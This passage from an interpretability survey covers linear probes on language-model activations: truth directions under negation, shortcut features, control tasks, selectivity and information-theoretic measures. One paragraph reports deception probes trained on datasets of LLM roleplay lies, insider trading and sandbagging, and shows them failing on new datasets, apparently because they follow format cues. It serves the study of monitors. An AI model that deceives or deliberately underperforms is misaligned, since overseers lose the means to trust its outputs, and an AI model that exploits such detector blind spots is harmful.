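Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, credit Levinstein and Herrmann with showing in 2023 that classifiers trained on activations to detect lies can fail on negated statements. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found a likely reason by plotting the activations of LLaMA-2-13B along the directions in which they varied most. In early layers, true and false statements about cities separated in one direction and their negated versions in the opposite direction. The two directions became perpendicular in later layers, then aligned in layers after that.

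In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained logistic probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,116 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", using the activation at the final full stop. To measure how the probes behave when the surface cue and the meaning disagree, they tested each one, at its own layer, on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia."

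On held-out affirmative statements, the probes were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they ranked almost every false statement above almost every true one. In the middle layers, probes trained only on affirmative statements ranked the negated ones correctly too. The native scores did not show this difference between layers.

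The early probes may have detected whether the city and the country in a statement belong together. A match makes an affirmative statement true and a negated one false, so a probe for matches would score near 1 on affirmative statements and near 0 on negated ones. Marks and Tegmark suggested a similar feature, which they called "close association". Poulis and colleagues conclude that early probes may capture surface features such as sentence polarity, meaning whether a statement is affirmative or negated. Matching is a better candidate than polarity, which these probes can't have detected because every training statement was affirmative.

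Such a feature is a shortcut, but it is hardly a surface feature in the strict sense, because it requires some knowledge of geography. A classifier trained on word counts would probably do badly on these data, since neither "Paris" nor "France" alone indicates whether the statement is true. The conflict set exposed a shortcut that surface baselines would probably have missed. The network has to combine the match with the negation to rank negated statements correctly, which is an exclusive-or like the one in Leung's adjective task.

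### Two truth directions and their shares by layer

Bürger and colleagues had accounted for the failure on negated statements with two directions. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Apart from noise, the activation is

h = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P,

where μ is an average activation. The polarity-invariant direction t_G separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not". The polarity-dependent direction t_P separates them one way for affirmative statements and the other way for negated ones. For the city statements, τ·p is +1 exactly when city and country match, so t_P is the direction of the match.

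A mean-difference probe trained on affirmative statements has weights proportional to t_G + t_P. On negated statements, the classes differ by 2(t_G − t_P), so the gap between their scores is proportional to |t_G|² − |t_P|². This is the earlier formula for meaning and cue, with t_P as the cue.

Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance in the activations each direction explained. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38 percent and t_G about 10 percent. At layer 12, each explained about 33 percent. By layer 16, t_G explained more than t_P, whose share was shrinking. If these shares are roughly proportional to the squared lengths of the two vectors, the formula predicts a reversed ranking at layer 7, a score near chance around layer 12 and a correct ranking in later layers. The formula is only approximate for logistic probes like these, but it fits the observed reversal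 and recovery well.

Bürger and colleagues analysed layer 12 and concluded that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace. Poulis and colleagues argue that this layer happens to be in the middle of a transition, where the match direction is fading and the general truth direction is growing. The two-dimensional account is still correct for layer 12, but it doesn't describe a fixed property of how the model represents truth.

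Poulis and colleagues also compared layers, but only by the cosine between probe directions. For the simple factual tasks, directions differed among early layers and were more alike among late layers, with a sharp change in the middle. They do not report a transfer matrix, and Alpman and Altun's probes transferred well despite low cosines, so we don't know how a truth probe from layer 7 would score at layer 20. If enough of t_P remains at layer 20, the probe might still rank affirmative statements correctly, but this would mean that a shortcut had transferred. Computing the transfer matrix separately for affirmative and negated statements would show whether this happens.

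### Removing the match cue from the training data

By the same formula, training a mean-difference probe on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements should fix this, because t_P cancels in the difference between the class averages, leaving t_G. Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on city statements and their negations generalized better than probes trained on the affirmative statements alone. Most of the gain was on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary. Training on both "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" also helped on the other datasets, although neither template contains "not".

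Negated statements also test whether a probe relies on plausibility, because negation often makes true statements improbable. For example, the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France. Marks and Tegmark found that the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B gave it was 0.85 for affirmative city statements and −0.63 for negated ones. They also trained plausibility probes on text that was neither true nor false and ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. These probes classified affirmative vocabulary statements accurately but did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability were negatively correlated. A truth probe that ranks negated statements correctly therefore can't be relying mainly on plausibility, but one that ranks them backwards may be relying on either plausibility or the match,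 since negation reverses how both relate to truth.

Probes that work on entirely different material are stronger evidence for a general truth direction. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at layer 25 on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" and tested it on affirmative, negated and paired city statements. Its AUROC averaged 0.96 across the three sets, so it must have been at least 0.88 on the negated statements, even though the sums share almost no vocabulary with the city statements. But probes trained on equations with two operations generalized only weakly.

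### Swapping the dataset or the vocabulary

Testing on a new dataset changes many cues at once. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues asked whether truth probes that fail on new data had detected factual awareness or only fitted spurious correlations in their training sets. They found that training on more than 40 datasets improved generalization. That makes sense if each dataset has its own shortcuts, because a cue that helps on one will often hurt on another.

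A probe that generalizes may do so only at some layers. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to tell whether a question asks about the causal direction that a short story supports or about the reverse. They trained the probes on stories from CLadder, a benchmark that uses real-world causes and effects, and tested them on stories from CounterBench, which uses nonsense words. CounterBench's adjacent questions are about direct causal links, and its transitive questions are about links that run through another step. The table gives accuracy in percent, with chance at 50.

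| Layer | CounterBench, adjacent | CounterBench, transitive | CLadder, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55.6 | 50.6 | 98.8 |
| 8 | 65.0 | 70.0 | 97.5 |
| 12 | 59.4 | 57.5 | 98.1 |
| 16 | 50.6 | 60.6 | 99.4 |
| 20 | 76.9 | 89.4 | 98.1 |
| 24 | 84.4 | 91.3 | 98.1 |
| 28 | 72.5 | 85.0 | 95.0 |

Layer 16 had the best native score but was one of the worst on new data. Ding and Zhang describe transfer up to layer 16 as near chance, although the scores at layer 8 are clearly above chance for sets of 160 questions. They chose layer 24 after seeing the results, so its scores are probably slightly too high, but layers 20 and 28 also did much better than the earlier ones.

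They suggest this happens because early and middle layers tie the causal direction to the particular things in the story, whereas layer 24 represents it more abstractly. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that the label is partly confounded with the format of the question. If the stories in both datasets tend to mention the cause before the effect, a probe could succeed on both by detecting whether the question keeps that order. Replacing real words with nonsense would not remove this cue.

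A test with reworded prompts gives some reason for concern. Ding and Zhang wrote the same 80 questions in five ways, including a passive version and a Chinese one, and tested whether layer 16 probes trained on one version worked on the others. Probes trained and tested on the same version reached at least 95 percent, but those tested on a different version averaged 67 percent. A probe trained on the passive wording scored 50 percent on the original. The CounterBench scores were also poor at layer 16, so the test is worth repeating at layer 24.

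Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, removed vocabulary cues more thoroughly. They built sequences that follow a repetition rule such as ABBA, which gives "cat dog dog cat" in one vocabulary and "oil pig pig oil" in another. Each input contained two complete examples and the first three words of a third. They trained probes on one vocabulary to identify which of six rules the input followed, then tested them on the other. All six rules were four words long, so the probes couldn't use length to tell them apart.

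Accuracy was highest in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, where a similar probe became worse at identifying the last visible word. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that middle layers turn information about words into abstract rules. The success across vocabularies supports the claim about abstract rules. The drop in word identification is harder to interpret, because these probes received only what each layer adds to the residual stream, and the stream itself may still carry the word.

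They also measured how similarly the model represents the two vocabularies, but in that analysis some rules had three words and others four. This difference in length could have made the representations of matching rules look alike in both vocabularies, so the probes are the better evidence.

### Probes that fail at every depth

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, found no layer where probes escaped shortcuts, although the truth and causality results might suggest that a deeper layer would work. They trained probes to grade language learners' proficiency from their essays, using seven text-embedding models and nine collections of essays in seven languages. They measured agreement with the official grades by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large errors more than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement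 and 0 for chance.

| | Held-out essays from the same collections | A collection left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, average | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Surface baseline | 0.446 | 0.336 |

The surface baseline used only essay length, average sentence length and average word length. The probes beat it by 0.141 on familiar collections but by only 0.043 on new ones. The loss appeared at all the depths tested, for both linear and nonlinear probes. The best layer for a new collection also varied irregularly, so a researcher couldn't have picked it in advance.

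Part of this loss may have causes other than shortcuts. A left-out collection often brought a new language, new essay topics and a new way of grading. The range of grades differed too. All but 2 of the 806 Italian essays fell in the lowest three levels, and kappa tends to be lower when the true grades vary little. These changes also affected the surface baseline, but the probes lost more of their score than it did. Most of their original advantage over the baseline seems to have depended on the particular collections.

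Deception probes have failed more severely. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, released three datasets of honest and deceptive responses written by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, covering roleplaying, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). On five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes trained and tested on the same dataset averaged an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91. When probes were tested on a dataset they weren't trained on, the average was 0.468 across all 30 combinations of model and dataset pair. Probes trained on roleplaying and tested on sandbagging scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on all five models, which means they usually ranked honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones.

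The sandbagging data consist of answers to multiple-choice questions, whereas the roleplaying data are free-form dialogues. Even the 1-billion-parameter model's probe was nearly perfect on the sandbagging data, which makes a format cue likely. However, these results come from one layer per model, a little over a quarter of the way up. In Llama-3.1-8B, that is about layer 9, where Poulis and colleagues' truth probes still ranked negated statements backwards. Deception probes might also recover in the middle layers, and a sweep over all layers would test this with little compute.

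### Which feature wins when two are crossed

A larger experiment on crossed features gives some idea of which shortcuts to expect. A probe trained only on Spanish code and English prose can separate them by language or by whether they contain code. Its answers on Spanish prose and English code show which feature it follows. The experiment ran this test on Qwen3-1.7B for 663 pairs drawn from 37 text features, using activations averaged over each passage.

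Each feature can be given a strength, like a chess player's rating, so that the difference between two strengths predicts how far the probe leans towards one feature. For pairs left out of the fit, the strengths correctly predicted which feature the probe favored 96.5 percent of the time. A feature's strength depended mostly on how far it moved the average activation, as the formula |u|² − |v|² implies.

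Spanish text and leetspeak (spelling with digits in place of letters) were among the strongest features, while lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. Making a weak feature more blatant, for instance by making every sentence of a passage a lie, barely affected the probes and changed the winner in only one pair. So for the harmful-request probe, a consistent difference in language or format between the two classes would probably dominate whatever the model represents about harm.

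Language was strong in the early layers, weak in the middle and strongest near the end. A probe in the middle layers is therefore less likely to confuse language with the intended property, and moving it to the last layers could make that confusion worse. Lying and sycophancy were among the weakest properties at every depth, so no choice of layer would have protected a probe for either one from this kind of confusion. Harmfulness varied more in the middle layers.

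In these tests, the two features agreed on every training example, whereas most real datasets contain some examples where they disagree. Adding counterexamples weakened the shortcut, and their number mattered more than their share of the training data. A researcher with a conflict set can therefore add part of it to the training data, as long as she keeps the rest for testing.

### Domain shift and shared cues

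A probe can fail on new inputs without having used a shortcut. Poulis and colleagues placed the question "Is the following correct?" before each city statement and "Answer:" after it, leaving the statements and their truth unchanged. At certain layers, probes trained on the bare statements became much worse at ranking the framed ones, and for the simple factual tasks the truth directions in the two formats were almost perpendicular. The framing didn't make any cue in the statements disagree with their truth, so the model most likely represented truth along a different direction in the new format.

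It can be hard to tell why a probe transfers poorly. In counting tasks by Poulis and colleagues, a probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country scored an AUROC of 0.57 on statements about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82. The two-city probe may have detected only whether both cities are in the country. But listing five cities also makes the task harder and the statements longer, and the researchers say they cannot rule out an effect of length.

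The researcher can also collect a control set of inputs that are just as unfamiliar as those in the conflict set but in which the cue still agrees with the label. For a probe trained on city statements, affirmative statements about Spanish vocabulary would serve as the control set and their negations as the conflict set. If the probe works on the affirmative statements and fails on the negated ones, the new topic can't explain the failure. If it fails on both, the researcher learns little about shortcuts.

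A probe's success can also mislead, when the training and test data share a cue. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, checked for this in 25 models. They fitted mean-difference probes to 40 datasets, each built around one kind of grammatical error, and tested every probe on every dataset. Probes did better on datasets whose sentences resembled the training sentences in length and vocabulary. But when Li and Kim used a regression to remove the effect of these similarities, accuracy was still far above that of probes trained on shuffled labels.

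Li and Kim also reversed a cue in the training data instead of the test data. They paired improbable grammatical sentences with probable ungrammatical ones, so a probe that relied on probability would have learned to treat improbable sentences as grammatical and done badly on ordinary sentences. The average accuracy of each model's probes fell by at most 3.2 percentage points, and for some models it rose. These probes seem to detect more than length, shared words or probability. Li and Kim examined only the final layer, so their results don't show whether probes on earlier layers do too.

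## Control tasks and selectivity

Li and Kim compared their grammaticality probes with probes trained on shuffled labels. Such tests keep the activations but randomize the labels, which shows how well a probe can do when the labels are unrelated to the intended property. The best-known version is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) to measure how much a probe can gain by memorizing a label for each word.

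### How a control task works

Hewitt and Liang's main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe receives the activation for one word and must choose the word's grammatical category from 45 tags. The control task has four steps:

1. Draw a random tag for each distinct word in the data, drawing common tags more often so that the mix of labels stays realistic.
2. Give every occurrence of a word its random tag, whatever the word is doing in the sentence. If "run" draws "adjective", it is an adjective in "a morning run" and in "they run".
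3. Train a new probe of the same kind on the same activations with these labels.
4. Subtract the new probe's held-out accuracy from the real probe's. The difference is the selectivity.

Because the random tags don't depend on grammar, the new probe can predict them only by identifying which word an activation belongs to and outputting the tag it learned for that word. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed the share of test words that also appeared in training, plus the share it guesses correctly by chance among the rest.

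The activations came from the first layer of ELMo, a two-layer recurrent network from 2018 that was built quite differently from current transformers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
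| The same network with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network beats the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real tags but by more than 20 points on the random tags, so its small lead on the real task is no reason to think it found more grammar in the activations. The linear probe also memorized a great deal, which people easily overlook when they recommend linear probes for their simplicity.

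Cutting the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points and raised selectivity by 12 points. Training on fewer sentences and adding a well-chosen penalty on large weights also raised selectivity. Using fewer sentences probably helped because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of words. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular method at the time but did not improve selectivity. Stopping training early made little difference.

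A second task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. A network with one hidden layer scored 92.3 percent on the real task and 93.0 percent on its control, for a selectivity of −0.7. On this task, reducing the training data substantially lowered accuracy on the real task, so a remedy that works for one property may not work for another.

Hewitt and Liang also examined the tagging errors. The large networks often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, although the correct tag is singular. The linear probes made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the networks combined separate signs that a word is plural and that it is a name. If so, the probes themselves created a small surface shortcut.

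### Comparing layers by selectivity

Linear probes reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but their selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity, which is easier to decode there.

Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives control accuracy, which fell from 71.2 percent at the first layer to 65.2 at the second. Real accuracy also fell slightly, so the second layer's 5.4-point advantage in selectivity came entirely from words being harder to identify there. The explanation is still plausible, since the real probe lost almost no accuracy when word identity became harder to read. But selectivity would have risen about as much if both layers had held the same grammatical information.

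The comparison with an untrained network is more useful. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through a recurrent network with random weights, and a linear probe on the result tagged 96.3 percent of words correctly. ELMo's second layer was only 0.3 points more accurate, but the untrained network's selectivity was 20.6, nearly 11 points lower. The untrained network's probe therefore had much easier access to word identity, so the similar accuracy doesn't show that training added nothing.

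Selectivity also tends to rise with depth in transformers. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) built a part-of-speech control task for six languages and ran it on every layer of seven models. Selectivity was low in the early layers, rose through the middle ones and levelled off in the deeper ones. It was positive at all layers for every language except Igbo. Some of this rise would occur even if the grammatical information stayed the same, because word identity usually becomes harder to decode after the first few layers. Plots of selectivity by layer should therefore also show part-of-speech and control-task accuracy.

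Selectivity can be negative even for a property that the activations contain. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, probed two Pythia models at 19 points during training. Selectivity was negative throughout for two properties of sentence structure: the distance between grammatically linked words and a word's depth in the sentence's tree. The random labels depended only on the word, which is easy to read from the activations, whereas the real labels depended on the rest of the sentence. Negative selectivity here means that the real task was harder than memorizing words, not that the real probe had memorized them.

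The same study also shows the opposite distortion. Some probes predicted how common a sequence of words is, and no sequence appeared in both the training and test sets. The control probes therefore couldn't reuse memorized labels and did worse than guessing the average, which made selectivity higher than the real probe's score. Selectivity can thus depend as much on the overlap between training and test sets as on the activations.

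### Why a length cue passes the test

A control task detects a probe that memorizes a label for each word, but not one that relies on a cue shared by many words in a class. For example, ELMo builds its word vectors from characters, so a probe could recognize many adverbs by the ending "-ly". In the control task, "quickly" and "slowly" have unrelated tags, so the ending doesn't help and control accuracy is low. A probe trained on the real task can still use the ending and will look highly selective.

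Length works the same way for the harmful-request probe. Suppose the researcher trains it on 1,600 of her requests, half of them harmful, and length c (+1 or −1) agrees with harm in 90 percent of each class, as in the toy network. Then c averages 0.8 for harmful requests and −0.8 for harmless ones. A mean-difference probe gives the length direction a weight proportional to the gap of 1.6 between these averages.

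Now she shuffles the labels. Long requests are equally likely to end up in either class, so the expected gap is zero, and chance will typically produce a gap of about 2/√1600 = 0.05. The control probe has almost no length signal to use, so it gets about 50 percent of the held-out requests right. If the real probe relies only on length, it still gets 90 percent right, for a selectivity of 40 points. A perfect detector of harm would have a selectivity of 50. Both scores are high because shuffling breaks the link between length and label as well as the link between harm and label, so selectivity can't show which link the real probe used.

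High selectivity is weaker evidence than Barez and colleagues suggest when they write that it indicates a probe succeeds because the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. Leung's adjective probes were highly selective even in Gemma's earliest layers, where they could hardly have used anything beyond the adjectives themselves.

Surface-only classifiers can be highly selective too. Kokot and Poelman (2025), in *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations*, trained classifiers to separate yes-or-no questions from questions such as "who" and "what", and divided the gain over shuffled labels by the control accuracy. In Arabic, which can mark yes-or-no questions with a particle, a linear classifier using only TF-IDF counts of word fragments was right 90.9 percent of the time and had a selectivity of 0.92, meaning that it was nearly twice as accurate as its control.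 The best probe on the language model reached 85.7 percent and 0.20. (That 0.20 implies a control accuracy of about 71 percent, which is strange for shuffled labels in two nearly equal classes, so the gap between the two selectivities may not mean much.)

Kokot and Poelman also probed for the number of tokens in a question. Their best result, for Russian, had a selectivity of 0.68, which here means 68 percent less squared error than with shuffled labels. They treat strong selectivity as a sign that a model captures more than surface correlations, but token count is itself a surface feature.

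### Can activations help with random labels?

Hewitt and Liang say that only the probe can learn a control task, because the labels are random. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case that doesn't fit this claim. Their method places a trainable sequence of vectors before the text and has GPT-2 produce the label, without a separate classifier. They compared this with two ordinary probes on part-of-speech tagging, using both GPT-2 and a copy with its weights reset to random values. The table gives accuracy in percent.

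| Method | GPT-2, real tags | GPT-2, random tags | Selectivity | Reset copy, real tags | Reset copy, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Multi-layer probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Prompting is the worst of the three methods when judged by selectivity, but the best when judged by the reset copy. It scored barely above the 12.6 percent that comes from always guessing the most common tag, so it seems to learn very little about tagging without a trained model.

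Li and colleagues resolve the conflict by rejecting the assumption behind the control task. If only the probe could learn random tags, control accuracy would be about the same on any activations. It fell for all three methods when they reset the model, by 24 points for the multi-layer probe and 13 for logistic regression. A trained model apparently represents words in a way that makes it easier to attach any label to them, including a random one. (The much larger fall for prompting is weaker evidence, because that method has to work through the model, and a reset model can do very little.)

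The objection is sound, and Hewitt and Liang's layer comparison supports it, since they used the same kind of probe on every layer and still got different control accuracies. Control accuracy depends on both the probe's capacity and how easily it can decode word identity from the activations. When two ordinary probes use the same activations, word identity is equally accessible to both, so selectivity remains a reasonable way to choose between them, but it is much less reliable for comparing layers or models.

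Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, argue more broadly that limiting a probe or adding strong baselines helps to estimate how hard a task is to learn, but can't justify conclusions about the linguistic structure in a representation. Description length, a later measure, at least includes that difficulty in its score.

### Shuffled labels for whole texts

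A control task can give a word the same random tag in hundreds of sentences, but most requests occur only once. Aduah and Meyer concluded that control tasks don't apply to sentence-level labels, and compared their news-topic probes with probes on an untrained network. Most researchers who work with whole texts shuffle the labels among the texts and train a new probe.

This shuffled-label control does not measure a probe's capacity for memorization, as a control task should. A probe could memorize every shuffled label in its training set and still score at chance on the test set, because the test texts were not in its training data. Selectivity then equals accuracy minus chance.

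In a typical case, *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes on 13 models for a three-class label describing the state of the evidence a model has for its answer. Accuracy was 0.69 to 0.91 with real labels and averaged 0.332, about chance, with shuffled ones. These results show that the activations are associated with the labels, but a difference in length or vocabulary between the classes could have produced the same numbers.

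Bollepally and colleagues ran enough baselines to show how much the two comparisons can differ. The shuffled-label control for their emotion probe scored 10.6 percent, which gives the probe a selectivity of 53 points. But their TF-IDF baseline and a probe on the token embeddings would each have had a selectivity of about 44 points against the same control.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses two controls. The first shuffles the labels to check whether labels and activations are associated at all. The second is the relevant one for surface shortcuts, because it trains a classifier on short character sequences to measure how well the text alone predicts the labels.

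### Computing the chance level

Controls with shuffled labels are still worth running because the true chance level is sometimes far from the textbook value. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), probes on six models predicted the answers to a task about the colours of objects. A prediction counted as correct if the right answer was among the probe's ten best guesses, and every probe scored at least 0.82. But the task had only about eight colours, so a probe could score well by learning which colours occur and listing them all. Control probes matched or beat the real ones on all six models. Without the control, the study would have reported six false positives. This result doesn't show that the colour information was missing, since a score based on the single best guess might have separated the real probes from the controls.

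Transfer scores need the same check. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, wrote sets of four physics problems that differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of a laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. They trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict whether changing the detail would noticeably reduce the model's confidence in the correct answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.760 when they held out whole sets of problems.

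Mishra and colleagues then held out whole fields of physics, such as thermodynamics, and the AUROC was 0.750. This is well above the usual chance level of 0.5, but only slightly above the 0.734 they averaged when they repeated the analysis 1,000 times with shuffled labels. More than a third of the shuffles did at least as well as the real labels (p = 0.368), so the researchers say that they have not established generalization to new fields.

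A shuffled-label average of 0.734 is surprisingly high. Choosing the best of the model's 28 layers in each run would raise the average somewhat, but probably not that far. The shuffling may also have left some structure in place, for instance if each type of irrelevant detail kept its own share of positive labels. A researcher could not have guessed this figure, and to compute it fairly she should repeat the whole procedure for every shuffle, including layer choice and tuning, and keep related texts together.

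Beating the shuffled labels doesn't rule out surface features either. In the same study, a classifier that used only surface features of the problems had an AUROC of 0.612, significantly better than its own shuffled-label results (p = 0.015).

### Shuffles that preserve a suspected cue

A control can test for a particular cue if the shuffling preserves that cue's link to the label. To test for length, the researcher sorts the requests into length bands and shuffles the labels only within each band. In the example above, 90 percent of long requests are still labelled harmful after the shuffle, but those requests are chosen at random. A control probe can therefore reach 90 percent accuracy by detecting length. The table compares this with an ordinary shuffle, in percent.

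| What the real probe detects | Real labels | Control, labels shuffled freely | Control, labels shuffled within length bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 90 | 50 | 90 |
| Harm | 100 | 50 | 90 |

With the free shuffle, selectivity is 40 for the length probe and 50 for the other probe. With the banded shuffle, these fall to 0 and 10, which shows that the length probe detects only length. The remaining 10 points come from requests on which length and harm disagree, so a banded control can barely distinguish the two probes if length and harm almost always agree.

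The same idea applies when labels vary along a sequence. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained probes to follow the changing state of a sequence. For the controls, it gave each sequence the full series of labels from another sequence, which preserved the usual mix of labels at each position. On a task with six possible states, the control probes' accuracy averaged 0.175 to 0.179, in line with the 0.177 achievable from position alone and slightly above the one in six expected from uniform guessing. Probes trained on the real labels scored at least 0.938.

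Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used two controls for position in a harder setting. They had a model reason through a question step by step and stored its activation at each token it wrote. They then inserted each activation into a separate run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the answer was correct and "failed" otherwise. A linear probe predicted this label from the activation with an average AUROC over 25 tasks of 0.84 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

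The obvious nuisance is position, because earlier activations succeed more often than later ones. A probe could do fairly well by estimating how far along the reasoning a token is. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore trained two kinds of control probe:

- The origin control gives every activation at a given position the same random label, much as Hewitt and Liang gave every occurrence of a word the same random tag. It measures how well a probe can memorize labels for positions.
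- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, so the control measures how far that rate alone can take a probe.

The table gives AUROC, averaged over the 25 tasks. Selectivity is the real probe's AUROC minus the control's.

| Model | Real probe | Origin control | Selectivity | Within-position control | Selectivity |
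|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.552 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.197 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

The within-position control tests the effect of the nuisance variable, position, more directly. Position raised the control probes only 0.03 to 0.05 above chance, and the real probes did better on every task for both models. The smallest margin was 0.04, for Qwen on causal judgement questions, where the real probe scored 0.52, barely above chance.

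The within-position control covers only position counted from the start of the reasoning. Chains differ in length, so at token 80 one may be close to its answer while another has barely begun. The real probes could have used nearness to the end, or whether the current token is a number, and the control would not have revealed it. It would be sensible to also shuffle among tokens at the same relative position.

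Every cue-preserving control requires the researcher to name the cue first, and the choice of cue matters even when probes look equally good. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) trained many linear probes to detect whether a restaurant review was positive about the service. In the training data, opinions of the service and the food agreed 90 percent of the time. Klein then tested the probes on versions of the reviews in which only the opinion of the food had changed. Among the Qwen2.5-7B probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best, 0.966, the change in food opinion shifted the service score by 54 to 83 percent of the average gap between positive and negative reviews. All of these probes would have easily beaten a shuffled-label control.

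Training on data in which the two opinions were independent removed most of the effect. When such data are unavailable, a researcher can use labels for the nuisance to choose a better probe. Klein picked the probe with the best AUROC on a small conflict set of reviews where the two opinions disagreed. For Qwen, this reduced the average shift from 69 to 54 percent and lowered ordinary AUROC by 0.012, but the chosen probe still depended heavily on the food.

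### Controls for a transfer matrix

A control for a transferred score should go through the same transfer. When Mehrafarin and Konstas applied each probe to the other 24 tasks, the average AUROC was 0.66 for LLaMA and 0.63 for Qwen. Their within-position control probes, transferred the same way, scored 0.52 and 0.51, so the way success varies by position doesn't explain the transfer. They could not use the origin control here because the random labels for positions in one task are unrelated to those in another.

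Transfer between layers doesn't have that problem, since the inputs are the same at every layer and each word or request can keep its random label. The researcher can therefore build a second transfer matrix from control probes and compare it with the first, cell by cell. With Hewitt and Liang's word-level labels, the second matrix would show whether the directions that identify words stay the same between layers. If the labels are instead shuffled within length bands, it would show how well length alone transfers.

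In the toy network, the probe that relied mostly on harm fell from 100 percent accuracy at layer 4 to 90 percent at layer 20. A banded control probe trained at layer 4 would score 90 percent at both layers. The real probe's 10-point lead at layer 4 would disappear at layer 20, which would show that its 90 percent score there could come entirely from length.

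## Measuring what a layer adds beyond the words themselves

Several measures directly estimate how much information an activation adds beyond a request's length and words, something control probes do not show. These measures grew out of a dispute over whether probing can reveal anything about a network.

### The data-processing objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treated probing as a way to estimate mutual information, the number of bits by which an activation R reduces uncertainty about a label Y:

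I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R).

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty (entropy) about the label before anyone sees the activation, and H(Y | R) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards.

A network computes its activations from the text alone. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, this computation can lose information about a label but cannot add any. If different texts always produce different activations, which is almost certain with long vectors of real numbers, an ideal decoder could recover the text from them. The activations at every layer then contain exactly as much information about the label as the text does.

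Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers estimating this quantity should use the most accurate probe available, however complex, because a weaker probe underestimates it. This contradicts the advice to choose probes by selectivity. But with a perfect probe, researchers would learn nothing about the network that they couldn't learn from the text.

They also proposed control functions as a reference point. A control function c discards part of what an activation contains. Theirs maps each activation to the word at its position and then to a fixed vector for that word, which removes the context. The gain is

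G = I(Y; R) − I(Y; c(R)) = H(Y | c(R)) − H(Y | R).

To estimate what a layer adds beyond the words themselves, a researcher trains one probe on fixed word vectors and another on the layer's activations, then subtracts the second probe's average loss in bits from the first's. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. Fixed vectors from fastText, a word-embedding method, left 0.39 bits and multilingual BERT left 0.23, for a gain of 0.16. The gain was positive in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it was −0.13. The true gain can't be negative, so the probes must have missed some of what BERT's activations contained. For grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, the gain was positive in every language but never exceeded 0.55 bits.

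With perfect probes, the gain would measure how much a sentence reveals about a word's part of speech beyond the word itself, which depends on the language rather than on BERT. Pimentel and colleagues therefore urge researchers to study how easily a probe can extract a property, but they leave it to others to define "ease of extraction".

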